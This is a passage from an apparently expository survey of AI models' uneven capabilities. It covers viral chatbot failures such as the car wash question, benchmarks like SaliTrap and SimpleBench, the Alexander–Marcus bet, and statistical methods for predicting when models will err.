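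The way models take in text and images could also cause failures. Language models typically receive text in chunks of several letters and images as numerical summaries of small patches, so letters and fine visual details may be hard to recover. Reasoning can make up for this in text, for instance by spelling a word out, but it cannot restore a visual detail missing from the summary. Kelly and colleagues' results fit this account. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, the share of question families it answered correctly 16 times in a row fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones. More inspection doesn't necessarily help either. Artificial Analysis found that Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol on scientific images but scored about the same. However,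 GPT-6.2 Astra reached 90.2% on Kelly and colleagues' visual questions, so developers can largely overcome the obstacle, whatever it is.

Mollick considers missing memory a major cause, because a language model, unlike an employee, does not permanently learn from the tasks it does. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect result on the ARC-AGI-3 games partly supports him, since it depended on software that preserved the model's earlier reasoning. Memory can explain failures on long projects but not the miscounting of mugs in a single picture, so no single explanation seems to cover both.

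### Is the profile smoothing out?

Many weak spots are improving. Clock reading improved fivefold in a year, freelance work improved sixteenfold, and models caught up with people at drawing floor plans. The gap between the best and worst categories on Kelly and colleagues' test also narrowed between two OpenAI models released about two months apart. Measured by the same strict standard, the gap was 19 points for GPT-6 Astra, which scored lowest on vision, and 9 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored lowest on reasoning and language. However, that lowest score for GPT-6.2 Astra rests on only 18 families of questions.

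One argument for expecting this to continue, which Mollick attributes to the writer Tomas Pueyo, is that human ability is mostly fixed while AI ability grows, so even an AI system's weakest skill will eventually exceed the human level and the unevenness will stop mattering. Morris and colleagues also acknowledge that a sufficiently advanced system might teach itself whatever it lacks.

They still expect jaggedness to last. Mollick does too, because memory may be hard to add and a small remaining weakness can keep people involved. In his example, GPT-4.1 helped reproduce 12 medical reviews in two days, work that would normally take about 12 years of labour, but it could not email the original researchers for unpublished data.

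The two sides are partly talking about different things. Pueyo's argument is about how good the weakest skills are, while jaggedness is the gap between the weak skills and the strong ones. Strong skills are improving too, but tests can't measure this once models score near the maximum. A model that gets 98% on FrontierMath has almost no room to improve there, even if it later proves theorems that nobody could prove before. Any index of jaggedness built on such tests will fall as the weaker scores catch up, whether or not the underlying abilities are converging. The evidence that weak skills are improving is therefore much better than the evidence that the profile is flattening, and the level of the weak skills matters more to a user deciding what to check.

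### How a published profile would help

A pocket calculator has an extremely jagged profile, since it beats people at arithmetic and can't do anything else. Its limits don't surprise users, because they know what it can do and that never changes. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) attributes the difficulty with generative AI to uneven reliability combined with users' inability to infer where it is high or low.

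The value of knowing a profile is easy to calculate. Suppose a system's tasks fall into $K$ equally common categories, with accuracy $p_k$ in category $k$ and $\bar p$ overall. A forecaster who knows only the average has an expected Brier score of $\bar p(1-\bar p)$. One who knows the profile improves on this by

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2,$$

which is the variance of accuracy across the categories. The more uneven the system, the more a published profile helps. If a system gets 98% of one category right and 2% of another, knowing this lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.02. If the figures are 98% and 83%, roughly the average model's results on Kelly and colleagues' mathematical and visual questions, the score falls only from 0.086 to 0.080. The profile tells the user to be more careful with pictures, but most of the uncertainty is about which pictures.

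A profile also has to stay accurate. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found encouraging evidence that AI systems' profiles have broadly similar shapes and differ mainly in level. Factual memory, language and social understanding were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions and keeping track of hidden objects were among the weakest. Differences between companies' best models can also be small. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 overall on Epoch AI's capability scales but trails it in software engineering, with a score of 164 against 167.

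Ability levels change much faster than the shape of the profile, as they did between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2, so developers would have to publish new figures with every release. They could add them to the documentation that already accompanies their models. Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing the published profile with the one users experience, since people who write poor prompts, or whose work differs from the benchmark, may run into weaknesses that the developer never measured.

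## Case reports of chatbots failing simple questions

Few people read a model's documentation, and many probably learn about its weaknesses from screenshots of it failing a question that a child could answer.

Five of these failures became especially well known. Chatbots counted two r's in "strawberry" instead of three, and said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When people asked for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist, chatbots insisted that it did and produced other animals. They gave the usual solution to famous riddles even when someone had changed the key condition. They also advised people who wanted to wash their cars to walk to the car wash. The table gives exact dates only for the car wash question, and the other months are approximate.

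| Question | When it spread | Suspected mechanism | First models to answer reliably | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters in "strawberry" | Summer 2024 | Models receive text in chunks, not letters | Not established | Not established |
| 9.11 or 9.9 | July 2024 | In dates and software versions, 9.11 comes after 9.9 | Not established | Not established |
| Seahorse emoji | September 2025 | Many people wrongly remember one, and training data may repeat the mistake | Not established | Not established |
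| Altered riddles | No single date | The familiar version dominates the training data | Not established (some models still failed in November 2026) | Not established |
| Car wash | 15 February 2026 | Short distances suggest walking | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and three others, by 19 February 2026 | Four days at most |

Gemini 3 Pro was available in November 2025, before the car wash question appeared, and could answer it. Since at least one capable model predates the question, the four days do not measure how quickly developers fixed the problem.

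### The car wash question

On 15 February 2026, a user named Kévin posted a question on the social network Mastodon: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should they walk or drive? He had asked Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four said to walk. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that the post reached the forum Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments.

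Four days later, the AI company Opper published Wunderlich's larger test, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On the first run, 11 of the 53 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

| Correct answers out of ten | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 |
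| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The models' overall accuracy was 21% on the first run and 20% over the next ten, but the first run poorly predicted how individual models would do. Of the 11 that had passed, six failed at least twice in the next ten runs. Perplexity's Sonar answered correctly on the first run and wrongly on all of the next ten. Its one correct answer was to drive, on the odd grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres.

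Ten correct answers in a row do not prove that a model is reliable, because a model that is right 74% of the time will get all ten right in about one of every 20 sets of ten. Grok 4 had a perfect score in this test, but it answered "walk" when Opper asked it again later.

Many people said that humans would fail the question too, so Opper had the survey company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people, who also had to choose between the two options. Of these, 71.5% said "drive", which is a higher score than 46 of the 53 models got on the ten-run test (the article says 48) but still low for such an easy question. Some people probably read the question and still got it wrong, because random clicking could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of respondents had clicked at random.

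### The ambiguity objection

Jo points out that the question doesn't include the car's location. The car could already be at the car wash, or the person could want to walk over first to check the queue. In either case, "walk" is a sensible answer.

However, Jo also tested telling the model where the car is. With no extra information, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was wrong in all 20 runs. When Jo added that the user was at home and the car was parked in the driveway, it was right in only 6 of 20.

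The models' reasons also count against the objection, since most were about saving time and fuel and did not mention another reading of the question. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. When Jo asked Sonnet 4.5 how the car would get washed if the user walked, it corrected itself in 95% of the basic runs, though that question gives away the answer. So ambiguity may explain a few of the wrong answers, but not most.

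Making the model state its goal helped much more than telling it where the car was. Jo instructed Sonnet 4.5 to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result before recommending anything, and it was right in 17 of 20 runs. Its description of the task was mainly about the car in all 17 correct runs and about the person in the three failures.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 100 times out of 100 with the same short instruction. Jo then tried the instruction inside the 60-line prompt of a commercial app that coaches people for job interviews. Sonnet 4.6 was right in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another. In one case it recommended walking and then correctly explained why the car had to be there. Jo attributes the failures to other lines in the prompt that told the model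 to begin with its conclusion, which led it to choose an answer before reasoning about the question. A user who has seen a model answer correctly in a chat window could therefore be wrong to expect the same answer from an app built on that model.

### Results from later models

A later poll, Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, reports one answer from each of 34 models, including some released in April 2026. Twelve answers were "drive" and 22 were "walk". GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were right. Claude Opus 4.7 was wrong, although its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was right.

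Results from consumer chat apps are just as uneven. The blogger chorrocks collected 89 single answers for *The Carwash Test, Part II* between March and May 2026, using a version of the question that put the car wash 100 feet away, and marked 34 as failures. GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 failed with reasoning switched off and passed with it on, while GPT-5.4 failed both ways. With reasoning off, all four gave the same wrong answer word for word, so counting that as four separate failures would exaggerate the evidence.

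DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May. In March, two of the three modes in Mistral's app gave the right answer, but after Mistral changed the default model, none did.

None of these tests includes the leading models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

### From a screenshot to a failure rate

People share a chatbot's failures much more often than its successes. Suppose a million people each ask a chatbot one easy question, and it answers 99.9% of them correctly. A thousand people then have a failure to post, and the funniest failures spread. Someone who sees only those few could not tell this chatbot from a much worse one.

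A post also usually shows a single run. Kimi K2.5 answered the car wash question correctly in five of Wunderlich's ten runs, so chance would have determined whether a screenshot showed a right or wrong answer.

Later successes are also hard to interpret once a question has spread, because it may have entered the training data or the model may find it on the web. Perplexity's Sonar Pro answered correctly in four of Wunderlich's ten runs. It was right again in Opper's later poll, but it identified the question as the "car wash test" and cited web pages about it. Chorrocks could not tell whether DeepSeek had fixed R1 because of the question or for unrelated reasons. Researchers need new questions of the same kind to find out whether a weakness is gone.

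### Did the weakness go, or only the example?

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, wrote 100 pairs of such questions and tested ten models on them in July 2026. In the first version of each question, an unstated condition rules out the obvious choice, and a small edit in the second version removes that condition. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the sensible answer, because a person can carry a lamp.

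The second version is there because a model can get the car wash question right without taking the car into account. It might just tend to answer "drive", in which case it will give the same answer when someone only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash.

Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the more demanding option, such as driving, when the condition applies, and $p_R$ how often it does so when the condition is gone. Li and colleagues call the difference selectivity:

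$$S = p_A - p_R.$$

A model that always answers "drive" has a perfect $p_A$ but a selectivity of 0. The last column below covers only the 16 questions most like the car wash question, in which some object has to be at the destination.

| | $p_A$ | $p_R$ | Selectivity | $p_A$ when an object must be there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 | 100% |
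| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 | 28% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 | not reported |

The figures for people are somewhat flattering, because Li and colleagues kept only questions on which these raters mostly agreed.

Some models no longer had the weakness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 made no mistakes on the 16 questions about objects. GPT-5.4 failed more than half the time on these questions but was right every time on the other four kinds. A user who had heard about the car wash question and expected mistakes on similar errands would therefore have predicted GPT-5.4's failures very well, but would have been wrong about Gemini 3.1 Pro. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the ten models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

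The opposite mistake was more common in all ten models. Opus 4.6 usually answered each of the 100 original questions correctly, but on 19 of the edited ones it usually chose the demanding option unnecessarily. The viral examples would not lead anyone to expect this. A chatbot that tells someone to drive 50 metres for a gift card is less funny than one that overlooks the need to bring the car, and its advice still works.

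Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using seven models whose internal probabilities they could read. A model that understood the condition would favour driving at every distance. Six of the seven favoured walking to a nearby car wash, and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Across the models, the preference for walking faded with distance much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, except that the models leaned more towards driving at every distance when the destination was a car wash.

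The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving throughout. But it only weakly preferred walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away, so a small shift towards driving was enough to produce the right answer. In Wunderlich's test, where it wrote out its choice and a reason, it was right in only one of ten runs, so whether it answers correctly depends on how the question is asked.

### Impossible errands

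The SaliTrap benchmark of July 2026 tests a related weakness with requests that nobody could carry out. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) hid the impossibility among prices, distances and times that suggest a calculation. The requests include refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, carrying water in a slotted spoon, and buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. The benchmark has 1,145 items, with an average of six distracting numbers each. A model passes only if it points out the problem and does not go on to produce the plan or calculation.

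The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed only 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 passed 45.5%, and eight models passed fewer than 30%.

These figures are low partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the items. They gave each draft to one of four models. If the model avoided the trap, another model rewrote the draft to hide it better, and only drafts that had produced a failure could enter the benchmark. All four models, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 they later tested. Wu and colleagues say they designed the benchmark to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are, so Opus 4.7's score of 54.8% does not mean that it fails on nearly half of the impossible requests it gets from users. They kept up to five versions of each idea, so there are far fewer than 1,145 independent traps. They also did not test people, who might miss some of these traps too.

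The pass rate also does not show how often models detected the problem. GLM-5.1 passed only 27.1% of the items, but in another 44.0% it detected the trap early and then did what the user had asked. Together these make 71%, slightly more than the 68% for Opus 4.7, so the two models differed mainly in what they did after detecting the trap. A user who reads GLM-5.1's whole answer may find the warning there, but some models' warnings appear only in their reasoning, which users do not always see.

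Wu and colleagues then returned to cases in which four of the models had noticed the trap but gone along with the request. They told the models about the trap, or asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding story, and either way each model gave a fully correct response in more than 90% of these cases. The researchers conclude that models usually have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. That is convincing for these cases, but the models had already shown the knowledge in their first answers. The experiment is much weaker evidence about cases in which the first answer never mentioned the problem.

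Wu and colleagues told two models to check first whether a task was possible, and both models' pass rates rose. However, every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so an instruction that made a model more likely to call any task impossible would also appear to help. Li and colleagues found this kind of side effect with their paired questions. When they told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource in the question was missing, its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, but it chose the demanding option 31 percentage points more often on the edited ones.

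Newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI did better on SaliTrap than older ones. The pass rate was 10 percentage points higher for Opus 4.7 than for Opus 4.6, and 4 points higher for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.4, even though the newer model in each pair was used to help select the items. DeepSeek's V4 Pro did worse than the older R1, with a pass rate of 14.4% compared with 23.8%. The study did not test any Claude Fable or GPT-6 model.

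### SimpleBench scores

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, many of them with a trick. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page, the questions were meant to be easy for people and hard for the models of the time. In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the table on the SimpleBench website with 76.4%. Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Doroshenko. The website Tabbit now lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5%.

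Both scores are above the human average of 83.7%, but that average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. Its standard error is at least about 2.5 percentage points, so a lead of 3 points does not show that the models are better than people. The models have at least caught up with this group, and the evidence for their rapid improvement is much stronger than the evidence for their small lead.

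### The bet between Alexander and a reader

The blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus have argued since 2022 about what such failures mean. Alexander's *My Bet* describes a familiar cycle in which a company releases an impressive AI system, and then someone, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and argues that these require true intelligence. Alexander expected larger models to solve these tasks, because later models had fixed most of the failures on Marcus's earlier lists.

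Marcus agreed that later models were more likely to get any given example right, but he saw no reason to think the underlying problem had gone, in a passage Alexander quotes in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*. For Marcus, that problem is compositionality, the ability to understand or build a whole from its parts. He calls it his touchstone for AI in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*

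Alexander's bet was with a reader called Vitor, not with Marcus, and it was about image generators. In June 2022, these often drew the right objects but combined them wrongly. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, they might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 the best system would handle at least three of five such prompts, producing at least one picture that was correct in every detail within ten tries at each. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes the results along the way.

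| Date | System | Prompts drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander |

In September 2022, Alexander counted three successes and announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that he had won. Readers objected, and evaluators at Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, accepted only one of the three. He withdrew the claim. In June 2025, the writer Gwern, whom both bettors had named as judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

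The terms were generous, because one correct picture in ten tries was enough. A system that draws a prompt correctly 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But the extra tries did not affect the result, because ChatGPT 4o drew all five prompts correctly on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet but denied that image generators had mastered compositionality. He wrote that the five prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data, and that developers can train a model on many variations of a known problem. He then asked the same system for new pictures, including one of five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a bear with three heads. The system failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen clear failures in less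 than an hour, and he predicted that such examples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

Alexander had also found a prompt that was too hard for ChatGPT 4o, with a fox, a raven, a key, a basketball and a newspaper headline. He compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected better planning to solve it. The two agree that failures remained in 2025, but disagree about whether these show a limit built into language models or one that keeps moving to harder prompts.

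The evidence since then on how often models fail fits Alexander's prediction better. SimpleBench scores have doubled since 2024, and GPT-6.2 Astra rarely fails the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam*. Training on leaked questions could explain part of the rise on any one test, but probably not the improvement across so many different tests. Marcus may still be right that anyone who looks for failures in 2027 will find some, but a determined search can find failures even in a very reliable system, and he did not say how many prompts he had tried. Settling the argument would require writing new questions of one kind, trying them all on each new model, and publishing the successes as well as the failures.

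## Statistical and machine prediction of model errors

Statistical methods can search a full record of an AI system's successes and failures for patterns and forecast how the system will do on the next question. Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that such forecasting should be its own field, and that predictability should take priority over performance.

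A forecast about an AI system can concern any measurable outcome, such as whether an answer will be correct or safe. The forecaster can be a person, the system itself, or a separate model trained on the system's past results. It may have information about the question, the user and how other systems did on similar tasks. Forecasting is easier after the system has produced its output, but by then the user has already paid for the run.

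### Six cars with the same average

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show that systems with the same average score can differ in how predictable their failures are. All six score 62.5% on average. Car A does worse as roads get more winding, and car B does worse as fog gets thicker. The results of cars C and D depend on both factors, while those of cars E and F follow no simple pattern.

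In a simplified version, there are eight equally common kinds of road. Car A completes every trip on the five straightest and none on the other three, while car F fails three trips in eight on every kind of road. Anyone who has noticed the pattern can forecast car A perfectly, for a Brier score of 0. The best possible forecast for car F is a 62.5% chance of success on every trip, which scores 0.23. Car A's owner can avoid every failure by skipping trips on the three most winding kinds of road, but car F's owner has to accept the failures or stop driving.

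A predictable car can be better than a more accurate one. Suppose a completed trip is worth 1, a failed trip $-a$ and staying at home 0. Car A, whose failures are predictable, is then worth 0.625 per planned trip. A car that completes 90% of trips but fails unpredictably is worth $0.9 - 0.1a$, which is less than 0.625 when $a$ is above 2.75. Most passengers would put the harm of a crash far above that. For film recommendations, where failures do little harm, the more accurate system would be better. The case for putting predictability first therefore depends on how harmful failures are and on having an alternative when failure is predicted.

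The formal definition makes unpredictability relative to the forecaster. In its simplest form, it is

$$Q = \min_{\hat p \,\in\, F} E\big[S(\hat p(i), v)\big],$$

where $\hat p(i)$ is the forecast for item $i$, $v$ is the result, $S$ is a penalty such as the Brier score, and $F$ is the set of forecasting methods that some budget of data and computing allows. Car E might look random to someone who knows only about bends and fog, but not to someone who also knows the state of its tyres.

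A simple system's errors are not necessarily easy to predict. Anyone can predict the output of a spam filter that labels every message "not spam", but predicting which labels will be wrong requires recognizing spam, which is the task the filter was meant to do.

### How an assessor works

Researchers usually build an assessor, a model that predicts another system's success item by item, in four steps.

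1. Give the system many questions with known answers, and mark each of its answers right or wrong.
2. Turn each question into a list of numbers that describes it.
3. Set some questions aside, and train a statistical model on the others to estimate the chance of a right answer from those numbers.
4. Let this model forecast the results on the questions set aside, and compare its forecasts with the marks.

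Researchers often repeat the last two steps ten times, so that each question is set aside once. The AUC then measures discrimination. For calibration, many researchers use the *expected calibration error*. They sort the forecasts into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on), find the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more forecasts. A value of 0.01 means an average gap of one percentage point.

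A few well-chosen numbers can be enough to make useful predictions about when an AI system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* describes a contest in which simulated agents had to find rewards. Forecasting the overall success rate every time gave a Brier score of 0.248 (lower is better), and using each agent's own average gave 0.176. Adding the reward's size, distance and position lowered the score to 0.154. Knowing which agent was playing therefore improved the forecasts more than knowing the details of the task.

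Another assessor forecast whether versions of GPT-3 would correctly reformat messy data. The researchers withheld every request for which it predicted less than a 1% chance of success. This avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the right answers, so accuracy on the remaining requests rose from 55% to 69%. The assessor's inputs also included the size of the model and the number of worked examples in the prompt, which may explain part of its success.

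### Rating questions by what they demand

An assessor that learns from the wording of questions may pick up clues that don't help it predict errors on a new kind of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by the abilities it demands. Of its 18 scales, eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how much work it contains. An exercise with ten easy additions, for example, requires no more mathematical ability than an exercise with one, but it gives more chances to make a mistake. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess.

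GPT-4o rates every question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more, using written descriptions and examples of each level. Its ratings agreed well with those human raters reached after discussion. As a rule of thumb, about one person in $10^{\,l-1}$ can answer a question at level $l$, so nearly everyone can answer a level 1 question, but only about one person in a thousand can answer one at level 4. The scales therefore still use human difficulty, but they split it into separate abilities, and a model's balance of these abilities may be very different from a person's.

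A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it gets half the questions right, provided no other demand is higher. In the version published in *Nature* in 2026, a small DeepSeek model has abilities between 4.2 and 4.5 on three reasoning scales. A typical problem in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, demands between 0 and 2 on these scales, and the model solves 90.5% of them. The harder half of an Olympiad-style test demands about 4 or 5, and the model solves 13.3%. GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, demands less reasoning than the easier Olympiad-style problems, but the model does slightly worse on it (59.1% against 61.8%) because the questions also require scientific knowledge.

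Zhou and colleagues applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, tested 15 models on them, and trained assessors for each model. The table gives the average AUC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

| What the assessor knows | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The 19 ratings | 0.839 | 0.810 |
| The question's text, read by a fine-tuned language model | 0.840 | 0.788 |
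| An average of the question's words, as numbers | 0.805 | 0.740 |

On entire benchmarks excluded from the assessor's training data, the ratings gave an AUC of 0.75, and the other two methods lost much more accuracy. The ratings were also well calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.01 on familiar tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks.

These figures pool questions from very different tests, which makes prediction easier. GPT-4o got 27% of the chemistry questions right and 99% of those on date arithmetic. If every benchmark had the same number of questions, a forecaster who knew only GPT-4o's average score on each of the 20 benchmarks would have had an AUC of about 0.81. The assessor that used the ratings reached 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, so much of its success may come from distinguishing hard benchmarks from easy ones. The 0.75 on new benchmarks is more impressive because no such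 averages exist for them, although it could also partly reflect differences between whole tasks.

Errors on real requests would probably be harder to predict, because the researchers removed ambiguous questions and those on which two automatic graders disagreed. On new benchmarks, the assessors' AUC also fell more for models that reason before answering (by 0.05 to 0.11) than for the others (by 0.01 to 0.06). Zhou and colleagues attribute the larger drop partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for the best models. The strongest model they tested was OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and even fewer of the questions would be difficult for later models.

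### Scoring a model together with its assessor

Within a single benchmark, assessors have done much worse. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, trained simple assessors for 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions. Each assessor's only input was a numerical summary of the question's text. Most performed close to random guessing, and the best had an AUC near 0.7.

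PredictaBoard is a benchmark that scores pairs of a model and an assessor. A user chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and the assessor rejects the questions it rates riskiest until the model's error rate on the rest falls to that level. The pair's score is the share of questions that remain. In an invented example, a pair whose model gets 50% of questions right outscores one whose model gets 66% right, because its assessor is much better at identifying failures (a Brier score of 0.029, compared with 0.132).

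With real models, the best pairs of model and assessor did well when the user accepted a 20% error rate, but this limit was not very demanding, since the best model got 75% of all questions right without an assessor. The share of questions on which the pairs were usable fell sharply at limits of 10% and 5%, and was close to zero at stricter ones. The best pair at one limit was not always the best at another. The assessors did even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, whose puzzles they had not been trained on.

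A model that is right 98% of the time would meet the 5% limit without an assessor. An assessor would be useful for such a model only if it could identify enough of the remaining errors to meet a stricter limit, such as 0.1%. PredictaBoard's results give little reason to think that these simple assessors could do so.

### Does a model know when it is wrong?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, first released in September 2025, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model has information about its own uncertainty that no outsider can see. They trained two language models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen's predictions about Llama were right 78.2% of the time.

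The comparison gives no evidence of special self-knowledge, but it is a weak test because Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so someone who always predicted success would have done about as well as either model. When the two models could also see the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers better than Llama did, probably because Qwen knew more of the correct answers.

Xiao and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the records of eight models. The result, which they call a generalized correctness model, takes a question and a model's answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right. They compared its estimates with the answering model's own confidence, meaning the probability that model gave to "yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

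| Model that answered | AUC, own confidence | AUC, generalized model | Calibration error, own confidence | Calibration error, generalized model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

The generalized model was not trained on the records of Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B. It was better at judging whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct than a copy of Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record (0.87 against 0.84). But it checks answers more than it predicts errors, because it can use its own knowledge to judge whether an answer is right. Its predictions were about 7 percentage points less accurate when it was given only the question than when it was also given the option chosen by the model being judged.

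The predictor transferred better to new models than to new kinds of questions. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, it still ranked answers well, but its calibration error rose to 0.11. Adjusting its probabilities with 5% of the new data reduced the error to 0.03. An employer who wants reliable probabilities would therefore need some answers from its own work, marked right or wrong.

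In the GPT-3 study of messy data, the model's own confidence predicted its errors better than the assessor did. The largest version's confidence had a Brier score of 0.096, compared with 0.125 for the assessor (lower is better), and the smaller versions' confidence also beat the assessor. The assessor was at a disadvantage because it had to make its forecast before GPT-3 answered. Later training may have made models' confidence less informative. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites OpenAI's finding that training on human preferences significantly damaged calibration.

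A model's internal activity may still reveal something about what it remembers that another model's activity does not. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, trained simple classifiers to predict a model's correctness from either its own internal activity or another model's. Both kinds of classifier worked equally well overall, perhaps because models tend to get the same questions right. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activity was the better predictor for factual knowledge but not for mathematics. This makes sense if models store different facts but have difficulty with the same calculations.

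Studies of how models predict their own behaviour, as opposed to their correctness, also disagree.

- In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models saw the exact test questions and predicted how often they would behave in a certain way. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.24 with the measured rates. When the models saw their own past results instead, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, given the same results, reached 0.28.
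- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did no better than another model trained on the same data.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found the opposite for explanations. A model's explanations of its own behaviour helped others predict it more than explanations from other models did, even when those models were stronger.

An explanation may contain information that a bare percentage does not, which could reconcile some of these results.

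No 2026 study seems to use this method to test how well the leading models' stated confidence matches their accuracy. The closest evidence is from *Humanity's First Exam*, where models expressed no doubt in most of their wrong answers.

### Systematic and random error

All of these forecasters look for patterns in a model's errors, but some errors have no pattern. Running the same question many times separates the two kinds. If $A$ is the model's estimate on a single run and $x$ is the true value, then

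$$E\big[(A-x)^2\big] = \big(E[A]-x\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(A).$$

The first term on the right is the square of the bias, or systematic error, which is how far the average answer is from the truth. The second is the variance, or random error, which is how much the answers scatter.

Suppose a picture shows four mugs. One model counts five on every run, and another counts three on half its runs and five on the other half. Both have an average squared error of 1, but the first model's error is all systematic and the second's is all random. Averaging many runs corrects the second model's count but leaves the first's at five. A user could predict that the first model will count one mug too many and correct for it, but couldn't predict whether the second will count too many or too few on a given run.

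*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) used this method, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For multiple-choice questions, it applied a similar formula to the probabilities a model gives the options. Its main measure is the random share of total error, which is 0 if a model makes the same mistakes every time and 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent. The paper tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025.

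The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the random share of their errors became on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. When Hägele and colleagues divided the runs on each question into a shorter and a longer half, the longer runs were less consistent, though about equally accurate, so the fact that harder questions take longer cannot fully explain the pattern.

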